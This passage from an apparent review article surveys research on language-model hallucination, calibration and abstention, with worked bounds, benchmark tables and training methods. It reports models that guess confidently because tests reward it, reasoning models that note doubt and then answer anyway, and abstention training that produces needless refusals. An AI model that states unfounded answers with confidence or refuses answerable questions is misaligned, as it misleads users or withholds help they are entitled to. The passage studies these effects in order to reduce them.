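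2. It can reject a true statement. Let P be the share of the text made up of true statements that the model rejects. True statements come up in half of the trials, so these failures add P/2 to err_iiv, and P to 2·err_iiv.
3. The model's own probability for everything it rejects must add up to at least P − δ. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are no more than |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least P − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to false statements.
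4. Adding the accepted and rejected errors together gives the inequality.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, for the same reason it favours 0.7 in the opening example. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of the text, but the model gives them a total probability of 80%. Scaling all their probabilities down would then reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss begins to change under this scaling. If training has found every such improvement, δ is zero. A model with a small δ can still be inaccurate, since one that gave every statement the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

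### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, in that other people's birthdays don't help predict a missing one. If 1,000 people's birthdays come up in text equally often, and a training set contains 1,609 statements of those birthdays, all correct, then about 200 of the people will be missing from it by chance. No training algorithm can predict the missing birthdays any better than if they had been drawn at random after training ended.

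To minimise its loss, the model should give 80% of its probability to the birthdays it has seen and spread the other 20% evenly over every possible birthday for the 200 people whose birthdays are missing. That makes 200 × 365 = 73,000 possible statements, each with a probability of 1 in 365,000. There are 1,000 × 364 = 364,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000, and every statement about those 200 people falls just below it.

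The model therefore rejects 200 true statements, which make up 20% of the text, and err_iiv is 0.10. Since |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003, and δ is zero, the inequality gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197

The actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or about 0.199, because a random guess is occasionally right.

In practice, nobody can count the facts missing from a training set, but their share can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Removing one birthday statement at random leaves the text without that person's birthday if it was the only statement about them. The share of one-off statements therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will concern someone new. In the example, about 322 of the 1,609 statements are one-offs, or 20%.

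The paper's best-known result is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Strictly speaking, the percentage refers to statements in the training text, not to people. In the example, the 322 people who appear once are 40% of the 800 whose birthdays the model has seen.

The full theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

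err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of one-offs, N is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With 100 million examples and an sr of 0.20, the error rate must be at least 18%, minus δ. With only 1,609 examples, the square-root term is almost 2, so the theorem sets no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly sr, so the minimum for calibrated models in general can't be much higher than sr.

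Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, and the theorem already allows for such text. A calibrated base model says "I don't know" about as often as the text does for that kind of question, and guesses the rest of the time. Writers say it when they themselves don't know something, regardless of what the model knows. Someone who writes an obituary knows the date of birth, so a model imitating the obituary states a date, whether or not it has ever seen the right one.

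### Capital cities, citations and letter counts

The bound varies widely between kinds of facts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the paper's later version in *Nature*, contrasts birthdays with capital cities. Most countries' capitals appear many times in the training text, so the share of one-offs is zero and the bound places no minimum on the error rate. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

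Kalai and Vempala likewise see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate when it can learn the rule involved, such as the rule for comparing two numbers. A model can correctly say that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair, because the same rule applies to all pairs.

Invented references are among the most notorious kinds of hallucination. In one case, a US court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted made-up precedents. These errors are harder to explain because most publications appear repeatedly, on their authors' web pages, in indexes and in other works' references. The share of one-offs should therefore be low, so the bound does not predict many errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles reliably. A database built from the same training text could avoid this problem.

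Some errors come from how a model represents its input. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered two or three. The model receives tokens rather than letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model can also repeat errors in its training text, or fail because a question is unlike anything in that text. One-off facts are therefore only one source of hallucination, but they are the one for which the theory gives a numerical prediction.

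Simulations support this prediction. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites experiments by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination increased with the share of new facts in the training set. The relationship is harder to check in large commercial models because doing so requires counting how often each fact appears in the training text.

### Why the bounds do not make hallucination unavoidable

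The bounds apply to models that remain calibrated to their training text. A program that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give this example to rebut the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

In the birthday example, suppose the model answers "I don't know" instead of guessing the birthdays of the 200 missing people. Its error rate falls from about 20% to zero, but δ rises to 0.20, because the model now outputs "I don't know" in 20% of its statements and the phrase never appears in the training text. The model is then badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but its confidence in its answers can still be perfectly calibrated, since it gives 800 birthdays with full confidence and all of them are correct. The *Nature* version's conclusion that well-behaved models should be poorly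 calibrated refers to calibration as a predictor of text.

Abstaining would raise a base model's loss, so pretraining does not teach it to abstain. Post-training can reward abstaining, although developers often use tests that give no credit for "I don't know", as the next section explains.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model's tendency to produce statements that are not in its training data, which they call innovation, makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework. A calibrated model that has missed many facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability even if it is not calibrated. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds became weaker as the training set grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava ruled this out for any model that continues to innovate.

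The result depends on the strong assumption that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can tell new truths from new falsehoods. A proof of an open problem would also be missing from the training text. The result therefore gives no reason to think that a model must hallucinate whenever it says something new.

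### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, and the probability a base model gives that letter usually matches how often answers given that probability are correct. The answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so no single token's probability measures the model's confidence that the answer is Paris.

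A model that is calibrated on each token does not necessarily give calibrated answers. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated word by word, but mostly write gibberish.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration carries over in modern base models. They had each model answer every question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated in this sense if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

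They explain why pretraining could produce such calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. If each answer is scored as either right or wrong, lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the expected loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Developers usually train a base model until it has made most of the improvements that are this easy to learn.

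Because the model writes one token at a time, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards to make all the ways of saying "Paris" less likely. It can do this only if its internal activity already contains information about how likely it is to end up saying "Paris", but it does not need information about whether "Paris" is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first, because the final answer then depends on steps the model has not yet written. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The smallest models were calibrated about as well as the largest, although they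 got far fewer answers right.

Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through the mathematics problems step by step. On the easier set, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 attempts than that accuracy would justify. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation by giving several Qwen models a small amount of extra training to predict, from the question alone, which answers they would give and how often. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated. The researchers have fully proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no loss-reducing adjustment of this kind exists, but they have only partial results on whether pretraining finds these adjustments.

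The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say that tests built from common misconceptions do not meet this condition, so poor calibration on them would be consistent with the theory.

A calibrated base model can still hallucinate when asked about facts missing from its training text. If asked repeatedly for a birthday that wasn't in that text, it would give many different dates, each making up only a small share of its answers. Someone who asked only once would see a single definite date and no sign of the model's uncertainty.

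## How later training changes what a model admits

Post-training shapes whether an assistant replies with a definite answer, a hedge or "I don't know". It can remove some errors the model learned from its training text, such as common misconceptions. It also tends to make the model's confidence less predictive of its accuracy.

### Calibration before and after post-training

GPT-4 is the best-known early example. In 2023, OpenAI published charts of the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues reprint them. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards the match was noticeably worse.

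More recent open models show the same change. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The researchers tested the post-trained versions with and without the usual chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect.

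| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error, so most of the increase came from the training itself. That increase was small for the larger Llama model and severe for the smaller Gemma, which suggests that the details of the training strongly affect calibration.

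Rewarding correct answers is enough to cause some of this, because such a reward, unlike cross-entropy, is not a proper scoring rule. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, the expected reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier one, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 1. Preference training can have a similar effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the models developers use to score responses often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

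*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames developers' more general habit of optimising what they measure and rarely measuring calibration. Some of the damage is easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7% by adjusting its confidence, guided by a small pretrained model, without using any correct answers. No such adjustment helps, though, if confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, as with model B in the earlier ten-answer example.

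### When guessing pays

Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

If a wrong answer instead costs L points, the average score from answering is

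p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

In the ten-answer example, models A and B both score six without a penalty, so a test that counts only right answers does not distinguish them. With a penalty of 3, model A scores five, while model B is never confident enough to answer and scores zero.

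Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that adding specialised hallucination tests will achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing. They propose penalising wrong answers in the main tests and stating the required confidence in the instructions. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty.

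A model's accuracy can hide its errors. For example, in a September 2025 OpenAI blog post, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The last three rows apply the formula to their results.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
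| Points with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if the penalty for errors is close to zero. A penalty of 0.05 puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. The newer model's abstentions also look selective. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered 48% of the questions, as the newer model did, its share of right answers would have fallen to about 12%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ in other ways and the newer one may know more. The newer model still answered too often. Only 46% of its answers were right, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored higher by never answering.

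Rewards and penalties stated in a prompt can change a model's behaviour even without further training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only above 70% confidence. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

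Zong and colleagues then made the model give its best guess on every question it had declined. Counting those guesses, the model had originally given 81% of the answers it could get right. When the prompt merely told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it gave only 47% of them. The same instruction led Llama 3 to decline almost every question. A model's willingness to answer depends heavily on how people ask, and a high abstention rate may include many needless refusals.

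### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, no model can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions like this, as well as questions that rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Its main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

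Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain when information is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. When researchers removed the information needed to solve a problem, the models often invented it. Letting one of them reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

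The team also traced the effect through the stages of post-training in Tülu 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each stage. Imitation of good answers and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems then reduced it. Abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply during the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too few such questions.

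The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. These models seem to monitor their uncertainty without using it to control their answers. However, one of the models in AbstentionBench had learned to interrupt itself with "Wait" and criticise its own work, and when the researchers counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they also wrongly counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. Some of the written doubt was therefore probably a learned habit rather than a sign that the model had recognised an unanswerable question.

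These models date from early 2025, and the language model that judged abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The loss is also avoidable, since gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before answering too, yet it declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions. Still, the result shows that training a model to solve more problems can make it worse at recognising the ones it cannot solve.

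### Teaching "I don't know" from failures and disagreement

The most direct remedy is to train a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. In a well-known version called R-Tuning, developers do the following:

1. They ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Where the model was right, they keep the correct answer as the training example. Where it was wrong, they replace the answer with "I don't know".
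3. They train the model to imitate these examples, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The labels are unreliable near the edge of what a model knows. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point out that a lucky guess counts as knowledge and a badly formatted answer counts as ignorance. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity to separate questions the model could answer from those it could not, and kept only the quarter of the examples that the probe separated most clearly. Llama 3's combined score for answering known questions and declining unknown ones rose from 74.4 to 77.1 out of 100 on the trivia dataset used in training, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

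*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) proposes a different approach, based on agreement among a model's own answers. The model answers each question ten times, marking each answer "sure" or "unsure", and another model groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with it, and for "unsure" if fewer do. If seven answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the reward goes to "Canberra, sure" and "Sydney, unsure". When the trained model is used, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

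Agreement doesn't guarantee truth, since a model could give the same wrong answer ten times. An and Xu therefore add a separate reward for correct answers, which still requires an answer key. They compared their method with R-Tuning by training Llama 3 on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and testing it on other datasets. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, with abstentions counted as not correct.

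| Questions | Before training | R-Tuning | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used in training) | 48.8 | 40.5 | 59.4 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 68.4 | 26.3 | 61.7 |
| Natural Questions, search queries | 37.1 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| SciQ, school science | 65.3 | 14.6 | 52.4 |

R-Tuning had the better combined score on Pararel but lost most of the model's correct answers elsewhere. Judging by An and Xu's other scores, most of the answers lost on TriviaQA had become needless refusals, not errors. The agreement reward preserved many more correct answers, but the model still lost about four in ten on search queries. The difference may arise partly because R-Tuning teaches the model to tie refusals to particular questions, whereas the agreement reward teaches it to tie them to how consistently it answers, which is a property of any question.

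### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to refuse, developers can train it to report how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about each question, give an answer and analyse its uncertainty. It then stated a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81 and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

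Because the Brier score is proper, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being right. That highest average is p², which increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance honestly. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining would not work here, because an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would score 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer averages 0.09 and the deliberately wrong one still scores 0.

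Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a base model with seven billion weights, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The table compares this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. The unfamiliar questions come from six other datasets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

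| Questions | Measure | Base model | Ordinary reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | Right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The base model's stated confidence was also poorly calibrated. The good calibration of a base model's probabilities does not automatically carry over to the numbers it states when asked.

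The method lowered accuracy on familiar questions by about one percentage point, and the written analysis made responses more than twice as long. The model always answers rather than refusing, and the user decides how much confidence is enough. A version for mathematics first trained the model to imitate another model's analyses of uncertainty, then applied reinforcement learning. This gave the best calibration on unfamiliar questions, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

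For questions that come with documents to consult, *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for abstaining that depends on how well the model does in its other attempts at the same question. Suppose the model answers a question seven times and abstains once. If only one of the seven answers is right, the reward for abstaining is about +0.46, because another answer would probably have been wrong. If six are right, the reward is about −0.46. A right answer always gets at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most −1, so the method discourages needless refusals without rewarding errors more than abstentions. Across two models and three datasets, it reduced calibration error by 31% on average.

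### Rewarding a model for judging its own reports

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim instead for faithful calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how consistently it gives an answer. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine attempts out of ten and reports 90% confidence is faithfully calibrated, even though the answer is wrong.

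Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question several times and attaches a confidence score to each sentence.
2. The researchers compare each score with how consistently the other answers support the sentence. The share of sentences whose scores are close enough is the response's actual faithfulness, F.
3. They ask the model to predict this share. The accuracy of its prediction P is Z = 1 − (P − F)².
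4. Each response earns a reward for faithfulness, along with rewards for accuracy, ordinary calibration and correct formatting. If its faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the training multiplies the excess by 1 + Z.

Suppose three of a response's four scores are faithful, so F is 0.75. If the model predicts 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the multiplier is 1.96. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75. Among responses that are already good, training therefore gives more weight to those that the model judged accurately.

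Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with the same rewards but no multiplier, and to 0.84 with the multiplier. The multiplier made much more difference for Qwen3, whose score fell from 0.54 to 0.51 without it and rose to 0.83 with it.

Qwen3 was two percentage points less accurate when trained with the multiplier than without it, although still more accurate than before training. Llama's accuracy barely changed, but its Brier score was worse with the multiplier, at 0.26 compared with 0.20. Becoming more faithful can therefore make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right. The trained Llama was also more faithful than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.70, but it answered only 41% of questions correctly, compared with Gemini's 78%.

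### Whether the training teaches only a manner of speaking

One objection to all these methods is that a model might learn to say "I don't know" in reply to obscure-sounding questions without checking whether it knows the answer. R-Tuning's many needless refusals on new datasets are consistent with this.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide further evidence that stated confidence depends partly on a model's conversational role. They showed post-trained models a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was right. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The researchers tested all four options for each question, including wrong ones the model would not have chosen,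 so the extra confidence could not come from remembering how it had reached the answer.

One way to test the objection is to use unfamiliar questions. If training had only made a model sound more modest, its calibration could improve, but its confidence would still not separate right answers from wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, AUROC on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.50 with the ordinary reward to 0.68 with the Brier penalty, so the model had learned more than to sound modest in general.

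After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was useless on familiar questions, but the probabilities of the tokens in its answers still separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.72. The Brier penalty raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.69. In this case, the training may largely have taught the model to report a difference that its probabilities already showed. That is still useful, because users can read the stated confidence but don't see the probabilities.

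Liu and colleagues' method also transferred well. Adding the multiplier raised Qwen3's score from 0.75 to 0.85 on PopQA and from 0.20 to 0.82 on HaluEval, a dataset about detecting hallucinations. When the researchers trained on mathematical word problems instead of PopQA, the average over all ten datasets was still 0.81. A set of phrases suited to one topic would be unlikely to carry over so well. However, this measure compares a model's words with the consistency of its answers, so it does not show that the model can recognise a mistake it makes every time.

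The benefits of training also carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues' model still had a calibration error of 0.21 on these questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

Even good transfer could come from general clues about which questions are hard. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that knows no Māori. It can correctly decline every question in Māori just by recognising the language, whereas a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it can answer each one.

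## Reading uncertainty from a model's words, samples and activations

A model's stated confidence is only one sign of its uncertainty. Researchers can also examine the probabilities behind an answer, ask the same question many times, or record the model's internal activity. These methods can give conflicting results for the same answer, and each can fail in its own way.

### Four measurements of one answer

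*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example question of who directed *Fight Club*. The table shows four ways to measure a model's confidence in the correct answer, David Fincher.

| Measure | What a researcher does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Asks whether Fincher directed the film and records the probability of "Yes" | Access to the model's probabilities |
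| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | Only the model's text |
| Agreement | Asks who directed the film many times and groups the answers by meaning | Many answers, and a way to tell whether two of them mean the same |
| Probe | Applies a trained classifier to the model's internal activity | Access to that activity, and statements already known to be true or false |

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, so an estimate of its confidence in a claim depends on which words are counted. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 60%, other affirmative words such as "sure" 10%, "No" and its equivalents 15%, "probably" 12%, and irrelevant words the remaining 3%. If only "Yes" counts, the model's confidence is 60%. With the other affirmative words, it is 70%. If "probably" and the irrelevant words are excluded, it is 70% divided by 85%, or about 82%.

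Keeling and Street reject all three calculations. The last one ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude toward the claim, though it looks the most reasonable of the three. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of answering "yes" with a 12% chance of answering "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, as Dragonevskiy's betting test showed.

A stated percentage is the easiest measure to get, but the model samples it like any other text. If it writes "95%" in half its attempts and "80%" in the other half, a single reply shows only one of these figures. The model may also use verbal expressions of confidence imprecisely. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found that even the largest pretrained models they tested did not accurately represent what such expressions mean.

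### Semantic entropy for ten answers

Asking repeatedly avoids relying on a single reply. Suppose a model answers the *Fight Club* question ten times:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| David Fincher | "David Fincher" (3), "Fincher" (2), "It was David Fincher" (1) | 0.6 |
| Quentin Tarantino | "Quentin Tarantino" (2), "Tarantino" (1) | 0.3 |
| Sofia Coppola | "Sofia Coppola" (1) | 0.1 |

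Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. If p is the share of answers with a given meaning, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differed in meaning. Without the grouping, the six wordings would give an entropy of 1.70, because the calculation would count "Fincher" and "David Fincher" as different answers.

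A model that names Tarantino ten times out of ten also has an entropy of zero, so the measure misses any mistake that the model makes consistently. It also depends on settings that the user chooses. The most important is the temperature, T, which controls how the model's raw scores for the possible tokens become probabilities. If token k has a score of x_k, its probability is

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T)

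Suppose a model assigns "Fincher" a probability of 70% and "Tarantino" 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 84 to 16, and at 2 it becomes 60 to 40, although nothing in the model has changed. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the system keeps only the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability above 50%, the model will always answer "Fincher".

Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 without excluding any tokens, because that reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they know of no mechanism that guarantees the spread of answers reflects the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues' later account of calibration in base models describes part of such a mechanism, at least for answers given without reasoning first.

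### Probes and negated sentences

A probe needs only one pass through the model, so once trained it takes much less computation than repeated sampling. But it is hard to tell what a probe has learned. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who tested popular kinds of truth probe on negated sentences. The probes had learned to separate true statements from false ones, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

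A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. Doing worse suggests that the probes had picked up a feature that negation doesn't change. For example, a probe might respond to sentences that pair a film with its director, and so mark both "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Fincher did not direct *Fight Club*" as true. A probe might also respond to whether a sentence is the kind of simple, positive statement that appears on Wikipedia.

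Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a model's internal state as something like a belief. The state should track the truth, and it should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out true. The same method of reading it should work across subjects, and the model must use it to produce its output. Adding negated sentences to a probe's training data might fix its failure on negation, but it would not show that the state it reads meets the other conditions.

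### P(True) and P(IK)

A model can also judge an answer after giving it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights, nearly all of them base models. They showed a model a question and an answer it had given earlier, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "A".

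Without worked examples, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples in the prompt, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the largest model's answers were far more likely to be right if they scored above 50%. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before it judged one of them also helped, but less for code and long mathematical solutions than for short answers.

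Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, which makes sense because a model tends to write answers that it would also rate as plausible. A harder test replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after twenty examples. It was much better at ranking several answers against one another than at recognising that all of them were wrong.

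P(IK) is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it gives one. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was 67%. They added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict these labels from the question alone.

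The label measures success, and a model can succeed without knowing the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

The predictions worked well on new trivia questions but carried over unevenly to other tasks. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code. Neither training set included the mathematical word problems.

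| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Python code | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

After training on trivia alone, the model separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it could not, but its probabilities were inaccurate. On story completion it assigned low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always assigning 50%.

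P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%, although the training for P(IK) had included no such articles. Good hints for word problems also raised P(IK), and misleading hints raised it too, but by less.

A model could get many of these predictions right by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the team compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was only 5 to 7 percentage points higher on the questions it answered correctly than on those the other model did.

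Later work suggests that the good calibration in the 2022 study depended heavily on how the researchers posed the questions. Kissling and colleagues tested sixteen models on factual relations and found most of them overconfident, especially those trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. The best-calibrated estimates considered how a model's judgement changed when the researchers rephrased a statement.

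### Familiar names and invented answers

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the internal source of such judgements. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The film title *12 Angry Men* activated the "known" feature, while the invented title *20 Angry Men* activated the "unknown" one.

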